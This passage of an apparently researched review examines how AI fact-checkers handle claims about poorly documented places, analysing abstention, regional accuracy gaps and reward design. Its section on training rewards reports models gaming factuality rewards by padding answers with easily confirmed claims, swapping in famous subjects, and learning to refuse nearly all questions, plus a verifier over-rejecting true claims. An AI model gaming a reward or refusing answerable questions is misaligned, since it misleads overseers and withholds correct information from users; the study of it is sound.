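A developer could flag every claim without evidence as an error. In this example, that catches every false claim but also wrongly flags 10% of the true claims about the well-documented place and 70% of those about the under-documented one. Accepting these claims as true avoids false alarms but misses 40% of the false claims about the well-documented place and 90% of those about the other. Abstaining avoids both kinds of error but leaves 16% of all claims about the well-documented place and 74% of those about the other undecided. Real systems may have quite different abstention rates.

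Whether to flag or pass a claim without evidence depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. In the well-documented place, such claims are equally likely to be true or false, so flagging is better whenever a missed error is more harmful. In the under-documented place, 560 of these claims are true for every 180 that are false, so flagging is better only if a missed error is more than 3.1 times as harmful as a false alarm. That could easily be the case for a drug dose, but probably not for the year a ward opened. A developer who could estimate coverage in advance could use a different rule for each place. Tuning a single rule on well-documented subjects will produce far more false alarms about Tolmeru than the tests suggested.

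Leaving the undecided claims out of the score creates a different problem, because it can make the assistant look more accurate where documents are scarcer. Some researchers divide the number of supported claims by the total number supported or refuted, and call the result precision. In the example, precision is 720/840, or 86%, for the well-documented place and 240/260, or 92%, for the under-documented one, although 80% of the claims are true in both places. Precision is higher for the under-documented place because the chance of finding a contradiction there is one-sixth as high, while the chance of finding support is a third as high. Even if 40% of the claims about the under-documented place were false, twice the share in the other, its precision would still be 82%.

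### A million articles from memory

Saeed and Razniewski (2026) ran into this problem on a large scale in *LLMpedia*. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. The first article was about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied the subjects of later ones. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, then extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with the Wikipedia page on the same subject. Its instructions allowed it to label a claim "refuted" only if the page explicitly contradicted the claim.

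The table groups the sampled articles by how many links separate them from the article on Bush. The verdicts cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia page.

| Links from first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
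| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

In the random sample, Wikipedia had pages on 56.7% of the subjects. For the 433 subjects without one, the team searched other websites that it considered reliable and found usable pages on 311. These pages supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% unsettled. The results exclude the other 122 subjects. If all the claims about them were counted as unsettled, about 41% of the claims across the 433 subjects would be supported.

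Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the gap between the model's benchmark scores and its scores here is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". They argue that the refuted share stays at 2% or less at every distance, while the insufficient share rises as Wikipedia's coverage falls. On their reading, the model still gives mostly correct facts about obscure subjects, but the check cannot confirm them.

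The low refuted share does not show how many claims are false, because a verifier cannot refute a false claim if no document contradicts it. In the notation of the earlier example, the refuted share is (1 − p)r, where 1 − p is the share of claims that are false and r is the chance of finding a contradiction. A refuted share of 1.2% could mean that 2% of the claims are false and the verifier refutes 60% of them, or that 12% are false and it refutes 10%. Even if every verdict was correct, the share of false claims in the random sample could be anywhere from 1.2% to nearly 32%.

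A steady refuted share does not show that the error rate was steady, because false claims may have become more common while contradictions became harder to find. Between two and six links from the first article, the supported share fell by about a third. If the chance of finding a contradiction fell by the same proportion, false claims must have become roughly 40% more common to keep the refuted share near 1%. This estimate is rough, since the refuted share at six links is based on about ten claims.

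The team's comparison of topics has the same ambiguity. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote about the US civil rights movement, Wikipedia had pages on 83.0% of the model's subjects, and 17.4% of the claims about them remained unsettled. For Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, coverage was 70.3% and the unsettled share was 24.8%. The refuted share was 2.3% for both topics. The model may have been equally accurate on both, or it may have made more mistakes about Southeast Asia that could not be refuted using Wikipedia.

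A smaller test by the same team suggests that fuller evidence may expose more errors. To choose settings for the main run, the researchers checked 500 articles from a set of 5,000, most of them probably on subjects close to the starting point. With the settings they later used, Wikipedia supported 89.5% of the claims, refuted 4.5% and left 6.0% unsettled. The refuted share was nearly four times that in the random sample. However, in the main run, only 1.1% of claims in articles two links from the start were refuted, so something other than coverage may explain the difference.

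Some of the unsettled claims are certainly true. Other websites supported more than half of the claims about the 311 subjects missing from Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia-only check would have missed many correct facts. But in Min and colleagues' small test, the wider web supported only a tenth of the facts that Wikipedia did not. Both results could be right for their own samples, since the tests used different models and chose their subjects differently.

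The list of reliable websites also limited what the check could confirm. It names 133 sites, mostly American and British. The only national governments on it are the United States and the United Kingdom, and it has no newspapers from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The software read full pages from unlisted sites only if their addresses ended in .edu, .gov or .org, so a newspaper in Tolmeru with a .com address would not have qualified, however good its reporting.

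### False claims that no document contradicts

A verifier may fail to refute a false claim even when the claim is about a well-documented place. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how professional fact-checkers handled 100 misleading claims on the American websites PolitiFact and Snopes. The researchers set aside 25 that did not suit a text-based check, such as claims that depended on a manipulated image.

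The fact-checkers relied mainly on evidence that made the claim impossible for only 20 of the remaining 75 claims. They traced another 49 to their sources and showed that the source was unreliable or did not support the claim. They rejected five because no trustworthy evidence supported them, and one based on what experts said.

One claim was that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Nobody had published a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had reason to. The fact-checkers traced the claim to a false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. Another claim was that 90% of rural women and 55% of all women in Morocco were illiterate. Official statistics should settle such a claim, but no comparable figures existed. The fact-checkers rejected it because it relied on a ten-year-old document from the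 American aid agency USAID.

If r in the well-documented place were 20/75, or about 0.27, instead of 0.6, the probability that a claim with no evidence is true would fall from 0.50 to 0.35. A verifier that finds fewer contradictions leaves more false claims without evidence, while few true claims end up there because s is still 0.9. Finding no evidence is therefore a useful warning as long as searches usually find support for true claims, even if false ones are hard to refute.

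People reasonably reject the claim that half a million sharks were killed when they find no evidence for it because, as Glockner and colleagues point out, credible sources would probably have reported the killing. Rejecting a claim about a maternity ward in a district town like Tolmeru on the same grounds is unreasonable, since nobody would expect those sources to cover it.

The 27% figure may be too low for AI errors. Fact-checkers choose claims that have spread widely, and many of those are exaggerations or conspiracy theories. A chatbot often gets one detail wrong about something real, such as the year a hospital opened, and any page with the correct year contradicts it. Claims about events that a model has invented are more like the shark claim, since usually no page denies them.

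### Models that answer without enough evidence

Language models often give a definite answer when their documents do not settle a claim, rather than returning "insufficient" as the example assumed. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions and retrieved passages, calling the passages sufficient if they contained all the information needed for a definitive answer.

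Giving the models passages made them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that change is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. But when they did not, the models still gave many wrong answers. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident. A hotel listing and a page about national maternal care might be enough for a model to give a verdict on a claim about Tolmeru.

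The leading models also answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly when the passages were insufficient, some from memory and some by guessing on yes-or-no questions. These answers help a chatbot's user but are a problem in a verifier, because a verdict from memory appears next to retrieved documents that do not support it.

*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used 191 questions, nearly all on Mexican financial regulation. The search tool, which selected passages only by their similarity to the question, returned at least one passage for 135 of them. AI agents then read the passages and found that for 35 of the 135 questions (26%), the passages lacked some or all of the facts in the correct answer. A developer who treated every question with a retrieved passage as covered would have overestimated coverage considerably.

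Eleven models, including Claude Fable 5, correctly answered 95 to 98 of the 98 questions with complete evidence. On the 56 questions for which the tool found nothing, accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 89.3%. The regulations are public and probably appeared in the models' training text, so strong models could answer many questions without help. They would have less training text to draw on for questions about a district clinic. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no human expert has checked the answers or the evidence labels.

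A simple instruction can prevent much of the guessing. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions with material that often covered only one or two parts. By default, the models made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the missing parts, respectively. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and point out anything it did not cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. Llama also became slightly too cautious, withholding answers on 7% of the parts the material did cover.

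The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. For example, if the material said that most programmes required a score of 6.5 on an English test, a model might answer that the required score was 6.5. A verifier that makes the same mistake could read "most district clinics now have a maternity ward" and mark the claim about Tolmeru as supported. Mohammadi tested only 30 cases, and the newer of two AI judges found exaggerations in 17% to 19% of the covered parts, while the older one found them in 2% to 8%.

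A verifier can also return "insufficient" when it has all the evidence it needs. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a small open model check claims against collections so small that almost any search would find the right passage. The system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and for 33 of them the retrieved passages included the complete evidence. The model itself abstained in 15 of those 33 cases, and in the other 18 it reached a definite verdict that automatic safeguards overturned.

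One of the 18 was a false claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model found a sentence contradicting the claim and reasoned correctly that it was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The safeguard found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Anyone who saw only the final verdict might have concluded that the search had failed.

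### What people found behind the labels

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 audit of how often this kind of reading error affects VeriScore, which checks claims against Google results. Two members of the research team labelled 300 claims from biographies and other long answers without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Each annotator read up to ten search results for a claim and decided whether they supported it. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels.

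For 35% of the "unsupported" labels, both annotators thought that the search results did support the claim and the verifier had missed the evidence. The other 65% includes claims for which the annotators could not tell either way, so it is not the share of unsupported claims that were false. The annotators also judged only what the search results showed, not whether the claims were true.

These percentages may overstate VeriScore's accuracy, because they exclude the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably harder. The annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled. The difference between the labels is still large enough to change a score substantially. VeriScore found support for 35% of the claims in biographies by Llama 3.1 8B. If the audit's rates applied to all of those claims, the search results would have supported about 57%.

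The audit suggests an additional disadvantage for under-documented places, although it did not compare one place with another. A verifier labels more claims "unsupported" where it finds less evidence, so a larger share of its verdicts about those places would carry this less reliable label.

Whether a claim is labeled "unsupported" also depends heavily on the reference corpus. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of Llama's claims with support fell from 35% to 14%. The claims and the verifier were the same, but a reader who took "unsupported" to mean "false" would have concluded that the model's accuracy had more than halved.

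### When verdicts become rewards

These verdicts do more harm if a developer uses them in training, because a model can change what it writes to get better verdicts. For example, the main term of Chen and colleagues' reward is S / (T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value only if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than the term's current value.

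If an answer has ten claims and six are supported, the term is 6/11, or 0.55. Adding a true fact about the well-documented place, for which the verifier will find support with probability 0.9, raises the expected value to 6.9/12, or 0.58. If the fact is about the under-documented place, the probability is only 0.3, and the expected value falls to 6.3/12, or 0.53. The expected value is therefore higher if the model leaves out the year the Tolmeru ward opened, even when the year is certain to be correct. It is higher still if the model instead adds that maternity wards care for newborn babies, which any search would confirm.

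This reward counts a claim without evidence as an error, which amounts to the flagging rule. Chen and colleagues' full formula can also include a bonus for the number of supported claims, but that excludes true claims the verifier can't confirm. According to Amatya and colleagues, the bonus has a weight of zero in the released settings.

Rewards for refusing can have a similar effect. KnowRL, another training method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives two points for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives one for declining to answer. A model therefore scores higher on average by answering only if its chance of being marked correct is above two thirds. KnowRL marks answers against an answer key. If a developer used retrieval instead and counted missing evidence as an error, the model would score best by refusing every question about the under-documented place,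 even those it could answer correctly, because the verifier would confirm only 30% of its true answers. In the reproduction, models ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the questions when training used the released learning rate or skipped a preliminary stage. The team blamed those settings, but the runs show that a model rewarded for refusing can learn to refuse almost every question.

The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* works more like the passing rule. The paper defines a correct answer as one that evidence fully supports, but the reward it computes is zero only if the verifier finds a contradiction. A true claim about Tolmeru is therefore not penalized when the search finds no mention of it, but neither are most false claims about Tolmeru. With the probabilities from the earlier example, an answer containing two false claims would go unpenalized 16% of the time if they concerned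 the well-documented place, and 81% of the time if they concerned the under-documented one. Training would therefore do little to make the model more careful about places like Tolmeru.

The same method also abstains in one respect, since it discards any training question for which Google returned fewer than three usable documents. This is sensible because the verifier could not have judged the answers properly. But it probably removes many questions about poorly documented places, so the model would have to learn to handle such questions from examples about better-documented places.

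Training improved Qwen3-8B's biographies by the paper's own measures. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Here, "correct" means that the retrieved text supported the claim. If some of the removed claims were true local details that no page mentioned, the evaluation would have counted their removal as an improvement.

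The test on PopQA, a set of short questions with an answer key, avoids this problem. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same before and after training, at 20.2% and 20.6%. When it could decline, it refused 55.2% of the questions after training. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, but its correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18%. Since the model had not become less accurate when forced to answer, it must have withheld some answers it would have got right. This loss is small compared with the errors avoided, but it is an average, and the loss could be much larger for some places.

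Some evidence also suggests that models switch to better-documented subjects. In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method, a request for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa left the model with little to write, and it described the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead. For Kubota Beisen, a Japanese artist, it gave general facts about Japanese art and named more famous artists. These answers scored 0.67 and 0.74 for factuality, on a scale that stops just short of 1. They scored zero for relevance, but the relevance term could add at most 0.1.

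These examples do not prove that the reward caused the behaviour. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from this method, the lowest rate among the methods that wrote long answers. The reproduction also used only about a tenth of the original training steps, and it improved the supported share of claims in biographies by 1.1 percentage points. A longer run might exploit the reward more, or the original version might have avoided the problem.

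Neither *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* nor Amatya and colleagues' comparison reports results by region. The comparison uses four English datasets, and the test sets it lists for the five original methods are also in English, except for one set of Chinese questions. The loss of true local detail is therefore a prediction from how the rewards work, and no experiment here has tested it directly. Testing it would mean counting the true facts a model stops mentioning about each place, using questions about many countries and an answer key that does not depend on web search.

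## Tests of retrieval-based fact-checking across regions

Researchers can test how a verifier's errors vary by place by giving it known true and false claims from several regions. Few teams have published such a test. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 check 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions.

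### Six hundred statements from six regions

The statements came from an expanded version of Global-Liar, a dataset that the same researchers introduced in 2024. Half are true and half are false. Each is a single sentence from the upper half of an article published between April 2017 and September 2023. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unclear", and the team counted every "unclear" as wrong.

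Each model checked every statement under three conditions: with the statement alone, answering from memory; with Wikipedia, working as an agent that could look up pages in at most 15 steps; and with the article that the statement came from. The third condition imitates a search that always finds the right document. The table gives accuracy for Africa and North America.

| Model and region | Statement alone | With Wikipedia | With the article |
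|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, Africa | 43% | 19% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, North America | 75% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Africa | 66% | 24% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, North America | 97% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3, Africa | 67% | 58% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3, North America | 96% | 93% | 100% |

Access to Wikipedia made all three models less accurate in both regions. Sonnet judged 66 of the 100 African statements correctly from memory but only 24 with Wikipedia. When given the article, every model scored at least 97% in every region.

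However, the articles made the task very easy. Each false statement came with the fact-check that had debunked it, and each true one came with the news story that contained it. A model only had to notice whether the article endorsed or rejected the statement. The high scores show that the models could read a verdict someone else had written, but not that they could judge a claim about the Tolmeru ward from a budget table and a staff list.

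### Whether Wikipedia widened the gap

Coelho and colleagues count North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South. They report that accuracy averaged 29.5% higher for the North. That figure matches the average of nine ratios, one for each model in each condition. The average difference was about 13 percentage points.

They also conclude that Wikipedia widened the gap. It grew from 14.3 to 29.0 points for Sonnet. For Llama, it grew from 13.7 to 16.3 points, a net change of only eight statements. For GPT-4o, it stayed at about 19 points because the model lost about 32 points in both groups.

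Even Sonnet's result depends on how one measures the gap. Two groups that both score near 100% can only be a few points apart, so a gap in points often grows when a task gets harder for everyone. Comparing odds reduces this problem. From memory, Sonnet gave 11.5 right answers about the North for every wrong or unclear one, and 3.5 about the South, so its odds of being right were 3.3 times as high for the North. With Wikipedia, the odds fell to 1.70 and 0.52, but the ratio was still 3.3. GPT-4o's ratio was 2.4 in both conditions, and Llama's rose from 2.6 to 2.9.

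By this measure, Wikipedia made the task harder by about the same factor in both groups. That weakens the argument that thin coverage of the South caused the extra loss. Users there still fare worse, though, because Sonnet lost 44 right answers per 100 statements about the South and 29 per 100 about the North.

The team's statistical analysis doesn't settle the question, because it estimates one effect for each region and one for each condition but does not test whether the regional effect changes between conditions. It does show that region matters overall, with the odds of a right answer about a third as high for African statements as for those from Asia-Pacific, after allowing for model and condition. The analysis also treats the 5,400 answers as independent, although each statement appears nine times, so the results are less certain than the reported margins suggest.

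Regional losses do not neatly follow Wikipedia's coverage either. GPT-4o lost 43 points in Europe, more than anywhere else, and 24 in Africa. Wikipedia has far more articles about Europe, so coverage alone can't explain the difference. GPT-4o may have lost less in Africa partly because its score there was already low and had less room to fall.

### Wrong answers and unclear ones

The table gives the published counts of each kind of answer, which show what happened to the missing right answers. Each row covers all 600 statements.

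| Model and condition | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, statement alone | 390 | 26 | 184 |
| GPT-4o, with Wikipedia | 197 | 7 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, statement alone | 509 | 42 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Wikipedia | 291 | 24 | 285 |
| Llama 3.3, statement alone | 493 | 100 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3, with Wikipedia | 481 | 95 | 24 |

Wikipedia did not lead GPT-4o or Sonnet to make more false judgments. GPT-4o gave fewer wrong answers with Wikipedia than without it, and 197 of its 204 definite answers were right, compared with 390 of 416 from memory. Sonnet's definite answers were right 92% of the time in both conditions. The main drawback was that the models abstained more often with Wikipedia. These accuracy rates don't show that Wikipedia improved the models' judgment, because each model chose which statements to answer and may have skipped the harder ones.

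With Wikipedia, the models accepted fewer false statements as true. The number fell from 21 to 4 for GPT-4o, from 36 to 17 for Sonnet and from 89 to 69 for Llama. Coelho and colleagues write that all three models also called fewer true statements false with Wikipedia, but their counts show a decrease only for GPT-4o, from 5 to 3. The number rose from 6 to 7 for Sonnet and from 11 to 26 for Llama.

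The team did not publish these counts by region, so we can't tell whether African statements drew more errors or just more abstentions. The totals do set a minimum for the number of abstentions. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o gave only seven wrong verdicts across all six regions, so at least 74 of its 81 failures on African statements were abstentions ("unclear"). Sonnet gave 24 wrong verdicts in total, so at least 52 of its 76 failures on African statements were abstentions.

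The same reasoning applies to the gap between North and South. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o failed on 57 more Southern statements than Northern ones, and abstention must account for at least 50 of that difference. For Sonnet, abstention must account for at least 63 of the 87 additional failures. Llama failed on 49 more Southern statements but answered "unclear" only 24 times in total, so wrong verdicts must account for at least 25 of the 49. Users checking Southern claims would therefore mostly have seen GPT-4o and Sonnet decline to judge, but would have seen more mistakes from Llama.

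### What else could explain the scores

Coelho and colleagues attribute the low scores to a reference corpus that is too general for regional claims. The way the agents searched may matter just as much. Their tool could look up a page by name but could not search Wikipedia's full text. When a page was too long, the tool returned a list of headings, and the model had to request a section by its exact heading.

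In one example, GPT-4o was checking whether Vladimir Putin had criticised the lifestyle of "rich Africans". It tried to open sections called "Controversies" and "Racism and xenophobia", which did not exist, then opened "Public image" and answered "false". Wikipedia is unlikely to discuss quotes Putin never said, so the verdict may well have come from the model's training. In another example, the tool cut off a section on Boris Johnson's foreign policy mid-sentence. To separate bad searching from thin coverage, the team would have had to check by hand how many of the 600 statements Wikipedia could settle.

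With Wikipedia, both models' results fell more for true statements than for false ones, as one would expect if Wikipedia lacked much of the evidence. GPT-4o recognised 84 of the 300 true statements, down from 220, and 113 of the 300 false ones, down from 170. Sonnet's results fell from 264 to 111 for true statements and from 245 to 180 for false ones. Many of the true statements were ordinary news that an encyclopedia would not normally record. A model can often reject a false claim as implausible even if no page mentions it.

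The true and false statements came from different kinds of source, which weakens this comparison. The team took the true ones from leading news outlets in each region and the false ones from AFP Fact Check, a service of the French news agency Agence France-Presse. A model could have learned to tell a newspaper's plain sentence from a sensational rumor without knowing the facts. The mix of stories may also differ between regions. If the African news stories were more local than the North American ones, that difference, rather than the continent itself, would have made the African statements harder.

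The region labels are also imprecise. For example, the dataset lists a false claim that Johnson and the American politician Mike Pompeo supported Biafra's secession from Nigeria under Europe, although a reader might reasonably place the claim under Africa.

The team also replaced 48 articles from the original dataset because the links no longer worked or the text was shorter than 300 characters. The test with supplied articles required these replacements, but as a result every statement in the test has a source that is still online and reasonably long, which most claims about a district town do not have.

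### GlobalLies and the open web

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, used web search instead of Wikipedia, with claims that fact-checkers had investigated. Their dataset, GlobalLies, tests whether a model will write an article about something false. Researchers native to each region collected 440 false claims about the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries, then turned each into a request for an article. They added 400 requests based on true claims from the same fact-checking sources. This avoids the main weakness of Global-Liar, where a model could tell true claims from false ones by recognising the type of publication.

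The team also translated every request into Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the language from that of the place. Before any checking, Llama 3.3 wrote 69% of the false articles requested about Nigeria when the requests were in English and almost all of them when the requests were in Nepali.

To check a request, Llama wrote a short search query and sent it to Tavily, a search service for AI systems. It then read five documents and labelled the topic "factual" or "non-factual". The system refused to write the article if the label was "non-factual". The team settled on five documents after trying 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the same dataset, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new claims.

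Checking reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%. It also blocked many articles about true claims, which Llama had almost always written without the check. Khan and colleagues call this over-scepticism and suggest that the model usually labelled a claim "non-factual" when it found no clear confirmation. The instructions offered only two labels and did not specify which to use when the documents neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

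Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States, especially in English, Arabic and French. It was low in Igbo, one of the ten African languages in AfrIFact. For claims about the United States, the Arab countries, Iran, Nepal and Pakistan, the verifier often did best when it searched in the local language. Searching in Igbo did not reliably help with claims about Nigeria. These results support searching in the local language, but the benefit depends on whether the web has enough material in that language.

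The verifier's error rates, particularly the rate at which it rejected true claims, varied more between languages than between regions. Because the translated claims have the same content, a true claim that the verifier accepts in English but rejects in Igbo cannot have been rejected because the event was obscure. Either the search found less in Igbo or the model handled the Igbo request worse, and the published accuracy figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

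Fact-checkers had already written about every one of these claims, so they were better documented than usual. Khan and colleagues do not describe removing those articles from the search results. The verifier could therefore have reached the right answer by finding the original fact-check, as Coelho and colleagues' models did when given the article. A search would find no fact-check for a false claim that appears only in a social media rumor.

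### Whether the source filter removed local outlets

The GlobalLies verifier dropped search results from sources on a list of unreliable sites, which the team took from an earlier project on generating Wikipedia-like articles. If the list names only unreliable sites, as the description suggests, a small Nepali news site that nobody had rated would pass the filter. A list of approved sites, like the one used to check LLMpedia, would do more damage by excluding every local outlet its compilers did not know.

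Filtering out sites listed as unreliable can remove useful evidence. A state broadcaster may be untrustworthy about an election but the only outlet to report that a district hospital has opened. If the filter removes its report, a true claim about the hospital has no support, and a verifier with only two labels will probably reject it. Khan and colleagues do not report results without the filter, so their figures don't show how often this happened or whether it was more common in some countries than in others.

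The filter also protects the verifier from sites that repeat false claims, so removing it might reduce false alarms but increase missed errors. A fair test would check the same claims with and without the filter and count both for each region.

### What each test counts as failure

Coelho and colleagues penalised every abstention. In GlobalLies, rejecting a claim for lack of evidence counted as a success if the claim was false and a failure if it was true. The same verifier can score very differently under these two methods.

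A verifier that never found any documents would score 0% in Coelho and colleagues' test, because it would answer "unclear" every time. In GlobalLies, if it treated missing evidence as a sign of falsehood, it would reject all 840 requests. It would score 52%, because 440 of the requests are false, and it would eliminate misinformation completely. The 53% reduction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many true articles the check blocked.

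Rescoring Coelho and colleagues' results shows how much the treatment of "unclear" matters. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.8%, but it would have been 63.3% if every "unclear" had counted as "false" and 68.3% if every one had counted as "true". The gap between GPT-4o and Llama, 47 points in the published results, would have shrunk to 18 or 15. Much of the gap therefore came from how often each model answered "unclear" rather than how well it judged the claims.

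Wikipedia still lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Sonnet, whether "unclear" was counted as "false" or as "true". From memory, GPT-4o would have scored 83.2% under the first rule and 77.5% under the second, so Wikipedia would have lowered its score by 20 or 9 points respectively. With Wikipedia, the model must have withheld many answers that it would otherwise have given correctly. Joren and colleagues found instead that supplying passages made models abstain less. This may be because their passages often contained the answer, whereas Coelho and colleagues' agents had to find it and sometimes got only a list of headings.

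Half of Coelho and colleagues' statements and 52% of the GlobalLies claims were false. A chatbot's claims are more often true, so a verifier that rejects too many true claims would raise more false alarms in practice than its accuracy in either test suggests. For example, suppose a verifier rejects 30% of true claims and 90% of false ones. It would be right 80% of the time if half the claims were true, but 72% of the time if 90% were true. In the second case, three quarters of the claims it rejected would be true.

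### Newer chatbots with live search

The models in both tests date from 2024. It is hard to find a public test in which models from 2026 check true and false claims from several regions against the open web. General benchmarks don't replace such a test. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of the question set SimpleQA, found that 362 of its questions (8.4%) concerned the Global South. Of these, 128 were about Colombia and drew on the country's colonial administrative records. The other 234 are too few to compare the remaining countries of the Global South with each other.

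*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent study. It tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February 2026. The questions were in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and came from stories that six regional BBC services had published the same day. The table covers three of these services, including the French-language BBC Afrique.

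| Chatbot | US & Canada | Afrique | Hindi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 94.9% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 90.6% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 72.0% | 54.6% |

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%. Their averages for the other services ranged from 88.9% for Afrique to 91.3% for the United States and Canada. That 2.4-point gap is far smaller than the African deficit in Coelho and colleagues' test.

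That is encouraging, though the two tests measure different things. The BBC had published every fact in the questions, and other outlets must have reported many of them, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 90.4% overall without citing the BBC. The answer options also helped. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the team repeated one day's questions without them.

More accurate chatbots had a smaller accuracy gap between English and Hindi in percentage points, but their error rates did not always rise by a smaller factor. GPT-4o mini was 19.7 points less accurate in Hindi, and its error rate was 1.8 times as high as for the United States and Canada. Grok 4 was 10.9 points less accurate, but its error rate was 4.5 times as high. A user who trusts Grok 4 because it is nearly always right in English would get many more errors in Hindi.

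Most of the errors came from search. Suzgun and colleagues had language models sort 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it found a related source with different details. Failures to find a relevant source were concentrated in questions about local events and less prominent people and organisations. Hindi errors often concerned village incidents or local administration, the same kind of subject as the Tolmeru ward.

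One Hindi question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi story gave 7%, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%, and the chatbots answered from the English sources. A verifier checking the 7% figure could make the same mistake. It would find pages that appear to contradict the claim and return "refuted", even if the figures covered different years or groups of sailors.

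When the chatbots answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia (3.1% of citations) more often than Aaj Tak, the most cited Hindi news outlet (2.2%). Search also improved accuracy less in Hindi than in the other languages.

The gap may have causes other than language. BBC Hindi publishes more stories about local events, transport and education, topics that were harder for the chatbots in every region. When the team compared stories on the same topic, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. Also, all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the results.

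The part of the study closest to claim checking used only questions from the United States and Canada. The team inserted a false detail into each question, and the accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The other services had no equivalent test, so the study can't show whether chatbots accept false details more readily when the news comes from India or West Africa.

### Audits of news answers and their sources

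The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised an audit that covered more languages. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, poor sourcing in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

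The EBU concluded that the problems were not tied to a particular language, market or assistant, but they could still have been more common in some places than in others. The questions were also a weak test of uneven coverage. The German broadcaster DW (2025) gives two examples, "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" and "Can Trump run for a third term?" News organisations around the world have covered both subjects, so an assistant should find plenty of evidence in most of the 14 languages.

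Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, studied which sources search returns, not how accurate the answers are. They wrote a question about each of 1,901 news events from nine Latin American countries in April and May 2025, and sent it to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models with web search. They varied the question's language and the user's apparent location.

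When the user was in the country concerned and wrote in the local language, 41.3% of the news sources the search engines returned were domestic. For the language models, the share was 3.6 percentage points lower with GPT-4o mini and 11.6 points lower with Perplexity's Sonar. Domestic sources averaged more than half only in Brazil and Argentina. Countries with more registered websites generally had a higher domestic share, which suggests that the size of a country's own web limits what a verifier can find about it.

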